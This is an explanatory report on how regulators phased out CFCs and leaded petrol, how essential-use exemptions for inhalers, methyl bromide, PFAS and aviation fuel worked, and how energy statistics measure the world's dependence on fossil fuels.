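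The $1.9 billion also includes savings for motorists. Lead corrodes exhaust pipes and spark plugs, and the team expected drivers to save $914 million on maintenance and $187 million on fuel. Together these savings come to $1.1 billion, well above the refining cost, so the switch would have paid for itself even if lead had been harmless to health. Drivers could see the price of petrol at the pump but had no easy way to tell how much faster leaded petrol was rusting their exhausts. By the 1980s, much of what kept leaded petrol in use was lock-in, since unleaded was the better product for most drivers once maintenance and fuel savings were counted.

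Small refineries still faced higher costs than large ones, so EPA let refiners trade the right to use lead. From late 1982, a refinery that used less lead than the limit allowed could sell the difference to another. From 1985, it could also bank the difference for later. For example, a refinery that made 10 million gallons of leaded petrol in late 1985 with 0.3 grams of lead per gallon, when the limit was 0.5, could bank 2 million grams. In 1986, when the limit was 0.1, those grams would allow it, or a refinery that bought them, to make another 10 million gallons at 0.3. Schwartz and colleagues estimated that banking would save about $200 million over three years.

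The total amount of lead stayed the same under this system, but the refineries with the oldest equipment got more time. Newell and Kerr (2003), in *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption*, studied refineries from 1971 to 1995 and found evidence that trading led to more efficient decisions about when to install new technology. But Newell and Rogers judge that the flexibility probably led to more violations, and EPA had more checking to do than it expected.

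Refiners replaced the lost octane mainly by processing the petrol further. About 40% came from isomerisation, which rearranges petrol molecules so that they resist knocking. A third came from other additives such as MTBE, and most of the rest from refinery processes that were already common. Schwartz and colleagues expected the industry to meet the 1986 limit with its existing equipment.

Older engines were a harder problem, because some needed lead to protect their valve seats. GAO's *Air Pollution* (1986), a fact sheet from the auditing agency of the US Congress, explains that EPA relied on three studies of motor vehicles, which found that between 0.04 and 0.07 grams per gallon was necessary, so a limit of 0.10 was enough. GAO was responding to a congressman who had asked whether EPA had considered farm machinery. Concern about such engines was one reason EPA did not ban lead outright in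 1985. The ban came in 1996, 21 years after the first cars with converters, when few vehicles that needed lead were still on the road.

Other countries took longer. EPA's *Implementer's Guide to Phasing Out Lead in Gasoline*, written for foreign officials, describes governments that had already decided to remove lead but were unsure how to replace it or how the change would affect their refineries and vehicles. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for road vehicles, stopped in July 2021. Leaded fuel remained in use for aviation and a few other exempted purposes.

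### Forecast costs and actual costs

These two cases are mixed evidence that regulation turns out cheaper than its opponents predict, though environmental campaigners often cite them as proof. The evidence is mixed partly because forecasts of the cost of removing CFCs covered such different things. In 1988 the EPA estimated that halving CFC use and freezing halons would cost the United States $21 billion through 2075 and bring benefits of almost $3.6 trillion, nearly all from avoided skin cancers. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, the free-market think tank that published Lieberman's study, forecast costs of between $44.5 billion and $99.4 billion over a single decade for refrigeration and air conditioning alone. By the time of that forecast, the law required a complete phase-out by 1996, so the two figures cover different policies, and the gap between them doesn't show that either was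 wrong.

A better test is to compare the forecast cost of avoiding one more kilogram of a CFC with the price that buyers later paid for it. Hammitt (2000), in *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, did this for two sets of estimates. The May 1986 estimates, made before the Protocol, were far too high for CFC-11 and CFC-12 but slightly too low for CFC-113. The August 1988 estimates, made after the Protocol, appear to have been too low. Harrington and colleagues, who used Hammitt's earlier work, rated the 1988 estimates as accurate because only one of the two scenarios was too low and the other was about right. On either reading, the common claim that forecasts exaggerated costs is true of only some of the early ones.

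The lead forecast has had no such test. Harrington and colleagues list it as accurate but note that nobody re-estimated the costs. They suspect that the true cost was lower than EPA expected, since leaded petrol disappeared faster than the agency had predicted.

Their wider comparison covers 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 12 and underestimated that of 6. Many of the overestimated rules cost less than expected because they removed less pollution than planned. For federal rules, estimates of the cost per unit of pollution removed were too high about as often as they were too low. They were consistently too high only for rules that used economic incentives such as trading, which leave firms free to find cheaper methods than the regulator had thought of.

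Harrington and colleagues compared only regulators' forecasts, so they did not test industry's warnings, which get most of the attention in public debate. They do mention one industry example: early industry estimates for the American programme to reduce sulphur dioxide from power stations ran as high as $1,500 a ton, and permits later traded at about $150. Few cost forecasts of any kind have been checked against actual costs. More than two decades after Harrington's study, *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) drew its lessons from peer-reviewed studies of just 13 EPA regulations.

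### The two products compared

| | CFCs | Leaded petrol |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of use | Dozens of applications, mostly in cooling, foam and cleaning | Raising octane, and protecting valve seats in older engines |
| Performance gap | Very small in most aerosols; wider in cooling until new refrigerants were ready | Lead was cheaper to refine with, but cost drivers more in repairs and fuel |
| Lifetime of equipment | About 17 years for a refrigerator, which its owner could keep | Two decades for most older cars to leave the road; refineries adapted their plants |
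| Loss of older skills | Little; repairers learned to recover old refrigerant and handle new ones | Almost none; drivers used a different pump |

In both cases, substitutes did the same job, and most users had to learn nothing new. Specialists such as refrigeration mechanics did, but they needed only a short course on top of the trade they already knew. Nobody had to revive a skill that had died out. Some of the substitutes were also harmful, since many of the new refrigerants are strong greenhouse gases and the petrol additive MTBE contaminated groundwater.

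The rest of the economy also kept running during the change. The chemical plants that made new refrigerants had electricity, the engineers who redesigned refineries had computers, and diesel lorries delivered the parts. Neither case is therefore evidence of how well a society would manage the withdrawal of electricity or computing, because industry would need the technology being withdrawn to build its replacement.

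Another problem with drawing lessons from CFCs and leaded petrol is that people write about them because the phase-outs worked, while attempts that failed or stalled attract fewer historians. Even narrow products can prove hard to remove. Harrington and colleagues describe the American restrictions on aldicarb, an agricultural pesticide. EPA correctly forecast what farmers would use instead, but the substitutes worked far less well than expected, and the agency allowed aldicarb again in some areas.

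It is also hard to tell which of the favourable conditions mattered. CFCs had few producers, affordable substitutes and, by the late 1980s, strong scientific evidence of harm. Leaded petrol had much the same advantages, at least in the 1980s, and few companies made the additive. With only two cases that share all of these features, we cannot know whether a phase-out would succeed without one of them.

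The early history of CFCs allows a partial comparison between uses. Between 1974 and 1985, the same companies supplied CFC-11 and CFC-12 for every use, and the same disputed theory applied to all of them. American use in aerosols fell by about 95%, while use in everything else grew by about a quarter. The most obvious difference is that aerosols already had cheap substitutes, hydrocarbon sprays and pumps, while car air conditioners had nothing as convenient. But a deodorant is also much easier to give up than car air conditioning in a Texas summer, and the US government banned CFCs only in aerosols, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cheap substitutes.

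## Regulatory records of the uses that phase-outs exempted

When developed countries stopped making CFCs in 1996, hundreds of millions of people with asthma and other lung diseases still relied on inhalers that used CFCs to spray the drug. No replacement was ready for most of these patients. The parties to the Montreal Protocol had agreed on rules for exempting such uses in 1992, in Decision IV/25. Exemptions cover the uses for which nobody found a good enough substitute in time. A general-purpose technology has many such uses, so the record of exemptions may be a better guide to removing one than the main phase-outs are.

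### The essential-use test

Under Decision IV/25, a use of a banned substance is essential only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, including its cultural and intellectual life. There must also be no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. A household refrigerator keeps food safe, for example, but its use of a banned refrigerant could not qualify in 1996 if another gas would do the same job. Even an essential use gets new supplies only if users have taken every economically feasible step to reduce it and old or recycled stocks can't meet the need.

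The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), a group of experts that advises the Protocol's members, describes the procedure in its *Handbook on Essential Use Nominations* (2005). A company applies to its government, which decides whether to nominate the use and must submit any nomination by 31 January. A specialist committee reviews the nomination, and TEAP reports on it by 30 April. The members then decide at their annual meeting, and any exemption is for a stated quantity of one substance over a stated period. The government passes the permission on to the company, which still has to find a manufacturer willing to supply the substance.

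The American allowance of CFCs for inhalers in 2007 took more than two years to set. The government nominated its inhalers for an exemption in January 2005, and the Protocol's members authorised up to 1,000 tonnes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then worked out how much the manufacturers needed. EPA proposed 125.3 tonnes in November 2006 and, after two companies asked for more, raised this to 167 tonnes in June 2007, when the year was almost half over. The allowance for 2006 had been 1,002.4 tonnes.

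A list of exemptions can leave out a use that still has no full replacement, because users need no exemption for stocks from before the ban. Repairers relied on old CFCs in this way, and airlines still draw on stocks of halon 1301, which puts out fires in engines and cargo holds. EPA noted that up to 2007 no American request to make more halon had succeeded, partly because the stocks were so large. TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026) estimates that these stocks will run out around 2035, give or take four years.

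### Inhalers

In the 1990s the world used about 10,000 tonnes of CFCs a year to make some 500 million metered-dose inhalers, according to the European Commission's *Strategy for the phaseout of CFCs in metered dose inhalers* (1998). That is an average of 20 grams per inhaler, a pocket device that releases a fixed dose of drug with each press. CFC-12 pushed the drug out, while CFC-11 or CFC-114 dissolved it or held it in suspension. A company that replaced the CFCs therefore had to develop a new mixture that still produced particles of the right size to reach the lungs.

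It also had to do this separately for each drug. The Commission sorted the drugs into six categories, two of which accounted for about 80% of Europe's CFC inhalers. Those two had several competing brands, but some of the others had only one or two products, so patients had few alternatives if a new formula failed. Each new inhaler then needed approval as a medicine, and every country in the European Community conducted its own review.

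Regulators would not withdraw the old inhalers until new ones were on sale. FDA proposed to keep an inhaler's essential status until companies were selling at least one acceptable alternative with the same active ingredient. This protected patients, but it meant the last exemption could not end until the drug that took longest to reformulate had an alternative on sale.

Chemistry delayed the switch from CFC inhalers, and price probably did too. Dry-powder inhalers, which need no propellant, were already available for most types of drug. They made up as much as 85% of inhalers in some countries, mainly in Scandinavia. Some very young children could not use them, and outside those countries they often cost much more than generic CFC inhalers. Most patients could probably have given up CFCs years earlier if their governments had been willing to pay the difference.

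Companies that wanted an exemption also had to show that they were researching alternatives, report their progress in confidence, and teach doctors and patients about the new products. These duties at first applied only in developed countries. Two years before the developing countries' own deadline, the Ozone Secretariat's *Review of essential-use decisions* (2008) proposed wording to extend them to all countries.

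The Commission had expected Europe to need no CFC inhalers after 2003, but the world as a whole took longer. Annual use of CFCs in inhalers fell from a peak of about 10,000 tonnes in 1997 to about 300 tonnes in 2013, according to *Succes for the replacement of CFCs by HFCs in pharmaceutical aerosols* (2015), a page from the European fluorocarbon industry body EFCTC. The last two American products left the market at the end of 2013 (Reinberg, 2013, *Last two ozone-depleting inhalers being phased out*). The final exemptions were for 2015, and the remaining CFC inhalers were expected to disappear in 2016, according to *Complete phase-out of ozone-depleting CFCs*, from the United Nations technology centre APCTT. The use of inhaled treatment had doubled over those twenty years, so patients did not go without treatment because of the phase-out.

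Some of them may have borne a financial cost. In the United States, the cheap generic inhalers for albuterol, the most common asthma drug, used CFCs, while the replacements were branded products. Supporters of the exemption argued that without it, uninsured people on low incomes would lose access to treatment. DeCanio and Norman (2007) rejected this argument in *Economics of 'Essential Use Exemptions' for Metered-dose Inhalers under the Montreal Protocol*, concluding that government policies and companies' own assistance programmes could make a phase-out affordable without compromising anyone's treatment.

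Their study came out before the albuterol switch was complete, so it is evidence of what such programmes could do, not of what patients later paid. The disagreement was about what "feasible" meant in Decision IV/25. An alternative may be affordable for a country willing to subsidise it but still too expensive for a patient unaware of the subsidy.

Companies had their own interests in EPA's decision. One manufacturer told the agency it needed more CFCs to avoid a dramatic shortage of albuterol inhalers. Another, which had already increased its output of the new inhalers, urged the agency to allow none. EPA allocated no CFCs for albuterol in 2007.

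### Other exempted uses

Methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil, crops and timber, also destroys ozone. The Protocol has two exemptions for it, with very different results. Under one, farmers could ask for "critical-use" exemptions, which their governments had to nominate and justify to the other members. In 2016 the Ozone Secretariat still listed more than 230 tonnes for American strawberry fields. *Critical-use exemptions* (Ozone Secretariat, 2024) lists only one remaining use, 2.85 tonnes for young strawberry plants in Canada in 2025, and TEAP received no nominations in 2026. Controlled uses of about 62,000 tonnes had ended over thirty years.

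The other exemption for methyl bromide covers quarantine and treatment before shipment, which stop pests from travelling with traded goods. Countries do not have to nominate this use or keep it below a limit. The world used about 8,000 tonnes of the gas for these purposes in 2024, and since 2019 the gas has almost stopped declining in the atmosphere. The United States counts some treatment of soil for nursery plants as quarantine, while every other country that used methyl bromide this way treated it as a controlled use and phased it out.

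The comparison isn't entirely fair, because exporters who rely on the quarantine exemption often have to use whatever treatment the importing country demands. But some countries have cut their quarantine use of methyl bromide sharply. New Zealand reduced it from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 in 2024 by stripping bark from logs, using another gas and recapturing methyl bromide, although some of the fumigation moved to India. TEAP considers several alternatives at least as effective for treatment before shipment. A requirement to justify the exemption every year would probably have reduced use further.

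Chemical feedstock is a far larger exception. A feedstock is a substance that a factory turns into another chemical. The Protocol's definition of production excludes it, so factories can make it without passing the essential-use test. In 2024, countries reported 1.95 million tonnes of ozone-depleting substances for use as feedstock. This included at least 100,000 tonnes of CFC-113, ten times the amount of CFCs that inhalers used at their peak. CFC-113 was once a cleaning solvent for electronics. TEAP gives only a range for it because so few countries report it.

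Factories convert most of a feedstock into other chemicals, so little reaches the ozone layer if they control leaks. But the world still makes CFCs, and some of the replacements depend on other banned substances, such as the carbon tetrachloride used to make the newest refrigerants and foam gases. The Protocol's members postponed a decision on feedstocks in November 2025, according to IISD, a research institute that follows the negotiations.

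Leaded petrol is still used in small piston-engine aircraft, many of which need higher-octane fuel than unleaded road petrol. These aircraft released about 470 tons of lead in the United States in 2017, compared with roughly 172,000 tons from road vehicles in 1970. In 2022 the Federal Aviation Administration and the industry set a goal of ending the use of leaded aviation fuel by the end of 2030. A 2024 law requires airports that sold the usual leaded grade in 2022 to keep offering it until the end of 2030, or 2032 in Alaska, unless they first stock an approved unleaded fuel that suits nearly all piston aircraft. After these dates airports no longer have to sell leaded fuel, but the law does not ban it.

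The table gives the residual use for each case, meaning what remained as a share of use at its peak.

| Exempted use | Amount remaining | Peak for comparison | Residual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs in inhalers, 1997 | 10,000 tonnes | 813,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 (1974) | 1.2% |
| CFCs in inhalers, 2013 | 300 tonnes | The same | 0.04% |
| Methyl bromide, critical uses, 2025 | 2.85 tonnes | 62,000 tonnes | 0.005% |
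| Methyl bromide, quarantine and pre-shipment, 2024 | 8,000 tonnes | About 70,000 tonnes for all uses | 11% |
| Ozone-depleting feedstock, 2024 | 631,000 weighted tonnes | 712,000 weighted tonnes of feedstock (1993) | 89% |
| Lead from American aviation fuel, 2017 | 470 tons | 172,000 tons from road vehicles (1970) | 0.3% |

The CFC peak excludes communist and developing countries and all other CFCs, so the true shares for inhalers were lower. The methyl bromide figure of 70,000 tonnes is the 62,000 tonnes since eliminated plus today's quarantine use, assuming quarantine use was about the same at the peak. The feedstock figures are weighted by each substance's ozone-depleting potential and compared only with feedstock's own peak. The lead figures are for emissions, which for a fuel additive are close to the amount used.

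### Essential uses of "forever chemicals"

PFAS are a family of more than 10,000 synthetic chemicals with very strong bonds between carbon and fluorine. People call them "forever chemicals" because they, or the substances they turn into, last so long in the environment. Manufacturers use them in products such as waterproof clothing, refrigerant gases and seals for industrial machinery. In January 2023 four EU countries and Norway proposed a general ban on making, selling and using them.

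Decision IV/25 has influenced the European Commission, whose 2024 criteria for essential uses in chemicals law closely follow the decision's two conditions. But the PFAS proposal predates those criteria and relies on a different test. *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*, a summary by the law firm CMS, reports that a committee of economists and other specialists at the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) supports exemptions where alternatives are not yet available and a cost-benefit analysis justifies them. Like Decision IV/25, this test considers whether alternatives are available, but it compares costs and benefits instead of considering whether society needs the use. A luxury product could therefore be exempted if the costs of banning it exceeded the benefits, whereas Decision IV/25 would deny it an exemption however large the loss.

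The proposed EU restriction on PFAS has taken a long time to assess. It covers all uses except firefighting foams, which the EU restricted separately in 2025. *ECHA's update on the REACH restriction on PFAS* (de la Flor Tejero, 2026) reports that officials examined 14 sectors in detail, received more than 5,600 comments and then added eight more sectors. In March 2026 ECHA's risk committee adopted its opinion and the economic committee agreed a draft. Linklaters' *EU universal PFAS restriction process enters its decisive phase* reports that the risk committee favours a complete ban on scientific grounds, while the economic committee prefers a ban with exemptions for specific uses.

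Arnold & Porter's *ECHA Committees Advance Broad PFAS Restriction Under REACH* (2026) explains that the economic committee did not yet have enough analysis in some sectors to judge which exemptions to allow. The committee expects to finish its opinion by the end of 2026. The European Commission must then draft the law and put it to the member states, and the European Parliament and the Council will examine it. The general ban is still not law nearly four years after it was proposed.

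The ban could also affect substitutes from earlier phase-outs. The EFCTC points out that the proposal covers both gases that replaced CFCs in inhalers. The proposal also covers a replacement for halon in aircraft fire extinguishers. TEAP notes that the draft would exempt this replacement for 12 years in hand-held extinguishers, but not in a mixture that might eventually protect cargo holds. TEAP adds that some companies have delayed investment because they fear a ban. Regulators who consider banning a replacement may therefore prolong the exemption for the substance it was meant to replace.

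### Why the list would grow for a general technology

Exemptions worked well for inhalers because regulators could list the products, estimate how much CFC each needed and check every year whether an alternative had arrived. PFAS have far fewer uses than electricity, but regulators are already struggling to manage the list. Officials can handle a longer list by grouping uses by sector, but broad groups bring back the problem seen with quarantine, where a general category stayed open while the specific exemptions closed.

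The list of exemptions for electricity would also grow, because one exemption would lead to another. If a government banned electricity and applied Decision IV/25, a hospital's operating theatre would clearly qualify. The hospital also needs clean water, so the pumps and treatment works would have to qualify too. It needs drugs and spare parts, which means exempting the factories that make them, the refrigerated warehouses that store them, and the telephones and computers that staff use to order them. The factories' suppliers would then need exemptions as well.

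A simple calculation shows how far this could go. Let d be the share of electricity that passes the test directly, and m the extra electricity that suppliers need for each unit exempted, where m is less than 1. Those suppliers have suppliers too, so the total exempted share is:

d + md + m²d + … = d/(1 − m)

If 20% of use qualifies directly, the exemptions cover 67% of all electricity when m is 0.7 and 22% when m is 0.1. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates, but they show why inhalers were a much easier case. Making the drug, the can and the valve required no CFCs, so m was close to zero and regulators could exempt the inhaler without exempting its suppliers.

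A government could still ban the remaining uses, such as decorative lighting and patio heaters. It would be easier to list the banned uses, as the United States did with CFC aerosols in 1978, than the exempted ones. Such a ban could save a good deal of electricity, but society would depend on electricity as much as before.

Exempted uses also need an industry to supply them, and that industry may not be able to do so once it has shrunk. One company warned EPA that the only plant making CFC-11 and CFC-12 for inhalers was designed for far larger volumes, and that each cut in production made it less efficient and more expensive to run. Some manufacturers suggested making one last large batch and storing it. Nobody can store decades' worth of electricity. Hospitals could stockpile computers, but these wear out, and making replacements would require a modern chip factory, which costs billions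 of dollars that its owners recover by selling to the whole economy. A government that wanted to keep computers only in hospitals would have to pay for such a factory itself or let it go on selling to everyone else.

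## Energy statistics: the share of fossil fuels and how to read it

Many governments have promised to move away from coal, oil and gas, which still generate more than half of the world's electricity. The best-known record of their progress is the *Statistical Review of World Energy*, which BP published annually for decades. The Energy Institute, a professional body for people who work in energy, took it over in 2023. According to the 2026 edition, the world used 600.3 exajoules of energy in 2025, of which 517.7 came from fossil fuels. One exajoule is roughly the energy in 40 million tonnes of hard coal.

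Fossil fuels therefore supplied 86.2% of the total. Evans and Nam (2026) point out in *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* that this is the lowest share on record, and that coal, oil and gas each reached a record quantity in the same year.

### Why some sources say 86% and others 80%

Both figures are shares of primary energy, which is energy measured before conversion losses. A typical coal plant turns about a third of the energy in its coal into electricity, and the rest escapes as heat. A wind farm burns no fuel, so statisticians have to decide how to compare its output with the energy in coal.

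*How primary energy is measured has changed across our charts* (Ritchie and Rosado, 2026) explains the two main methods of measuring primary energy. Under the substitution method, statisticians count the fuel that a power station would have burned to make the same electricity, so if the station is 40% efficient, 100 units of wind power count as 250. Under the physical energy content method, 100 units of wind power count as 100. Nuclear power is an exception under the second method. A reactor makes heat to drive a turbine, much as a coal plant does, and statisticians count that heat, so 100 units of nuclear electricity count as about 300.

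The Energy Institute switched to the second method in 2025, which brought it into line with other bodies, including the European Union's statistical office, according to its *About us* page. It also recalculated earlier years, so the new series has no sudden jump, but anyone who compares an old edition with a new one will find one. Killough's *Annual benchmark global energy report shows fossil fuels continued to dominate* gives the fossil share in the last edition to use the old method as 81.5%. The extra five points under the new method did not come from any change in the energy system.

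Converting the 2025 figures back shows the size of the effect. This is arithmetic for illustration and not an official estimate. Hydropower supplied 16.1 exajoules, and DieselNet's *Energy Institute releases 2026 Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) lists 10.1 for solar and 9.8 for wind, which makes 36.0 in all. At 40% efficiency:

Fuel displaced: 36.0 ÷ 0.40 = 90.0 exajoules

New total: 600.3 − 36.0 + 90.0 = 654.3 exajoules

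Fossil share: 517.7 ÷ 654.3 = 79%

The fossil fuel share hardly depends on the exact efficiency assumed. Ritchie and Rosado give a range of 38% to 41%, which puts the share between 78.6% and 79.4%. Treating nuclear electricity like hydro, wind and solar, at 40% instead of 33%, raises the share to just under 80%.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly wealthy governments, puts the fossil fuel share for 2025 at "almost 80%", according to KeyFacts Energy, an industry news service. This is close to the old Energy Institute figure only by coincidence. The IEA uses the same method as the Energy Institute for wind and solar, but it also counts firewood, charcoal and other traditional biomass, which the Energy Institute mostly leaves out because it covers only commercially traded fuels. If both bodies count about the same amount of fossil fuel, the IEA's energy total must be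 about 50 exajoules larger.

Whether energy statistics count firewood affects how they show a switch to other fuels. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) reports that bottled gas, used mainly for cooking and promoted by the government in rural areas, was the largest source of growth in India's demand for oil products in 2025. When a family switches from wood to gas, its fossil use rises in both sets of statistics, but only the IEA's also show its wood use falling. The switch gives the family cleaner air in the kitchen but makes it dependent on gas deliveries.

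### A falling share of a growing total

The share of fossil fuels has fallen since the 1970s while the amount has more than doubled.

| Year | Fossil share | Fossil use (exajoules) | Fossil use per person (gigajoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | about 97% | about 221 | 56 |
| 2015 | 89% | 466 | 62 |
| 2025 | 86% | 518 | 63 |

The 1973 figures come from the IEA's historical statistics, with biomass removed to match the Energy Institute's method. The 2015 figures are calculated backwards from the growth rates Evans and Nam give for each fuel. New nuclear plants had brought the fossil fuel share down to 91% by 1986, the year of the Chernobyl disaster. Nuclear power grew much more slowly after that, and the share fell by only about two points in almost thirty years. Since 2015, wind and solar have helped bring it down by almost three more points.

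Fossil fuel use equals total energy use multiplied by the fossil share, so its growth rate is roughly the sum of their growth rates. Between 2015 and 2025, total energy use grew by 1.4% a year and the fossil share fell by 0.3% a year in relative terms, so fossil use grew by about 1.1% a year. If total energy use keeps growing at that rate, the share must fall by more than about 1.2 percentage points a year for fossil use to decline, compared with the 0.4 points it fell in 2025.

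Oil shows the same pattern over a longer period. Its share of the world's energy supply fell from 46% in 1973 to about a third in 2025, yet the world now uses far more oil.

Fossil use per person hardly changed over the last decade, so population growth accounts for nearly all of the increase in total fossil use. Fossil use per unit of economic output fell by about 15%, because the world economy grew by 2.7% a year. Someone can therefore argue that dependence is rising by citing the total, or that it is falling by citing the share or the amount per unit of output.

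World averages don't show that Asian and Pacific countries accounted for about 93% of the decade's increase in fossil fuel use. People there still use less on average than people worldwide, but many now own a motorbike or an air conditioner for the first time and would have more to lose if fuel supplies stopped. In those countries, at least, dependence has probably increased even where the fossil share has fallen.

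### Addition or transition

Some scholars doubt that the world has ever made an energy transition. Richard York and Shannon Elizabeth Bell argue in *Energy Transitions or Additions?* (2019) that new sources have usually added to the old ones. Coal's share of world energy fell as oil use grew, but people burned more coal than before. York and Bell conclude that building renewables won't remove fossil fuels unless governments also act directly to reduce them.

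The historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz goes further in *More and More and More* (2024). He argues that energy sources compete but also depend on one another. Coal mines needed timber to hold up their tunnels, for example, and by the early twentieth century British mines used about as much wood for props as the country had once burned for heat. Oil wells and cars need steel, which steelmakers produce mainly with coal. On this view, the growth of a new source can increase demand for an old one.

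The Energy Institute's figures for each decade fit the idea that new energy sources add to old ones rather than replace them. Oil met 61% of the growth in energy supply between 1966 and 1975. Coal was the largest source of growth between 1996 and 2005, long after people began calling it a fuel of the past. In the last decade, according to Ember's *Energy Institute Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), renewables met 31% of the growth and gas 34%. Coal use in 2025 was 2.8% above its 2014 level, which had looked like a possible peak.

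The energy historian Vaclav Smil accepts that transitions happen but stresses that they are slow. He estimates that coal took about sixty years to grow from 5% of world energy, around 1840, to 50%. Whether wind and solar have reached 5% depends on the accounting method. They supplied 3.3% of primary energy in 2025 by the Energy Institute's current method, but about 7.6% if one counts the fuel they displaced, as in the conversion above. Together they have grown fivefold in ten years.

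The historical pattern is strong evidence that a new energy source does not by itself remove an old one. It is weaker evidence about what happens when governments try to remove the old one, because for most of the period they wanted more coal and oil. Substitutes alone did not end CFC production either; that also took government limits.

Oil also spread largely through new uses such as cars and aircraft, which did little to reduce demand for coal. Solar panels supply the same grids as coal plants, so they can replace coal power directly. This has happened in the European Union, where wind and solar rose from 19% of electricity in 2021 to 30% in 2025, while generation from coal fell by 38% and from gas by 15%. Europe as a whole used 15% less fossil fuel than a decade earlier. Some of that reduction came from using less energy, and some may have come from industry moving abroad. The IEA notes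 that European, Japanese and Korean companies have closed chemical plants because they could not compete with American and Chinese producers.

The two sides disagree most about how much fossil fuel each new unit of clean energy displaces. The IEA estimates that clean technologies installed since 2019 avoided more than 35 exajoules of fossil demand in 2025, about 7% of the world's fossil use. But *Do Alternative Energy Sources Displace Fossil Fuels?* (York, 2012), which covered most of the world's countries over about fifty years, found that each unit of electricity from non-fossil sources displaced less than a tenth of a unit from fossil fuels.

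York's data end before solar power became cheap, so they may not describe the present. The IEA's estimate has a different weakness, because it compares 2025 with a world in which nobody had installed those technologies. If cheap solar power leads people to use more electricity, for example by running an extra air conditioner, it displaces less fuel than its output suggests. We can't measure this effect from annual totals, because they don't show how much electricity people would have used without cheap solar power.

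### How much of the energy needs replacing

Measuring energy use as primary energy makes the job of replacing fossil fuels look bigger than it is. Only about a third of the world's energy supply ends up as useful energy, such as the movement of a car or the heat in a room. The rest is mostly waste heat, which doesn't need to be replaced. Evans and Nam call the mistake of counting this heat as energy to be replaced the "primary energy fallacy".

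Replacing a petrol car with an electric one, for example, can reduce primary energy use without anyone driving less. The Energy Institute puts the efficiency of petrol cars at 12% to 30% and that of a typical electric car at 77%. At 20% efficiency, a petrol car needs 100 units of fuel to provide 20 units of motion. An electric car needs 26 units of electricity for the same motion. Primary energy use therefore falls from 100 units to 26 if the electricity comes from a wind farm, but only to about 63 if it comes from a coal plant with an efficiency of 41%.

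If fossil fuels lose the same two-thirds as energy in general, their 518 exajoules provide about 173 exajoules of useful energy. That is much less to replace, but it is still almost five times the combined output of hydro, wind and solar power in 2025. The comparison is rough because electricity also loses some energy between the generator and the user.

Not all fossil fuel is wasted in this way. Chemical companies use oil and gas as raw materials for plastics, and more efficient engines don't reduce the amount of carbon that plastics contain. The IEA reports that this use accounted for almost all of the increase in Chinese oil demand in 2025, and contrasts its lack of substitutes with the ease of replacing petrol in cars. The performance gap differs greatly between these two uses of oil.

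Replacement has gone furthest in electricity. According to Ember, low-carbon sources met all of the growth in world electricity demand in 2025 for the first time. Solar generation alone rose by 600 terawatt-hours, equal to about 70% of the growth in supply. An early and heavy monsoon in India also helped by filling reservoirs and reducing the need for air conditioning.

Meeting all of the growth in electricity demand only stops fossil generation from rising, however, and electricity makes up about 22% of the energy that reaches final users. Most of the increase in gas demand in 2025 came from heating buildings through a cold winter, while chemicals and aviation drove the increase in oil. In Pakistan, an extreme case, solar power went from 3% of electricity to 22% in four years, mostly because households and firms bought their own panels. Yet the country used 2.58 exajoules of fossil fuel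 in 2025, the same as in 2024, because increases in coal and oil cancelled out a fall in gas.

### France and Sweden

France and Sweden have cut the fossil share of their energy much further than most industrial countries. In 1973 France got about nine-tenths of its energy from fossil fuels, mostly imported oil. When oil prices rose, the government ordered many nuclear reactors, and nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from less than a tenth to about three-quarters by 1990.

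Oil alone supplied about three-quarters of Sweden's energy in 1970. The country already had large hydroelectric dams, and it opened twelve nuclear reactors between 1972 and 1985. Its towns later replaced most of the oil in their shared heating systems with wood residues and waste.

The table compares both countries with others, using the Energy Institute's figures for 2025. The last column is a further calculation that counts nuclear power by the electricity it produces, as with wind, assuming a nuclear efficiency of 33%.

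| | Fossil supply (exajoules) | Total supply (exajoules) | Fossil share | Fossil share, nuclear counted as electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 517.7 | 600.3 | 86% | 89% |
| Germany | 8.52 | 10.04 | 85% | 85% |
| European Union | 38.2 | 52.2 | 73% | 81% |
| France | 4.03 | 9.02 | 45% | 65% |
| Sweden | 0.61 | 1.65 | 37% | 47% |

France's fossil share depends heavily on how one counts the waste heat from its reactors, which makes up a large part of its primary energy. The Energy Institute also attributes to France all of the nuclear heat behind the electricity it exports. But France's fossil share is well below Germany's whichever way one counts the heat, and so is Sweden's, so a rich industrial country can replace much of its fossil fuel without becoming poor.

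Neither France nor Sweden has finished replacing fossil fuels after half a century. Oil accounts for 69% of the remaining fossil supply in France and 85% in Sweden, because reactors and dams did little to replace the oil used by lorries, cars and aircraft. Both countries also had advantages that others lack, such as Sweden's rivers and forests, or the single state-owned company that built France's reactors to a few standard designs. Both replaced fuels without giving up what the fuels provided. French homes, for example, rely on electricity more than in 1973 because many now use it for heating.

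### Why use is a poor measure of dependence

Energy statistics record how much fuel people use, not what they would lose without it. A hospital's diesel generator may run for only a few hours a year and so hardly appear in the figures, but patients could die without it during a power cut.

Countries now keep fossil plants partly as backup. Chinese power companies generated about 1.5% less electricity from coal in 2025 but opened almost 80 gigawatts of new coal plants, mainly to meet peaks in demand and guard against shortages. In the European Union, gas-fired generation rose by nearly 8% in the same year, partly because wind and hydro output was low. A country might get only 5% of its yearly electricity from gas and still need gas for half its supply on a windless evening in January. Its annual fossil share would be a poor guide to what would happen without gas that evening.

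High or rising use can also go with low dependence. American coal use rose by 10% in 2025, after several years of decline, partly because a sharp rise in gas prices led power companies to run their coal plants more and their gas plants less. These companies could therefore switch between the two fuels for at least part of their output, so they depended less on either one than one would infer from their purchases. A society that can choose between coal and gas may still need at least one of them.

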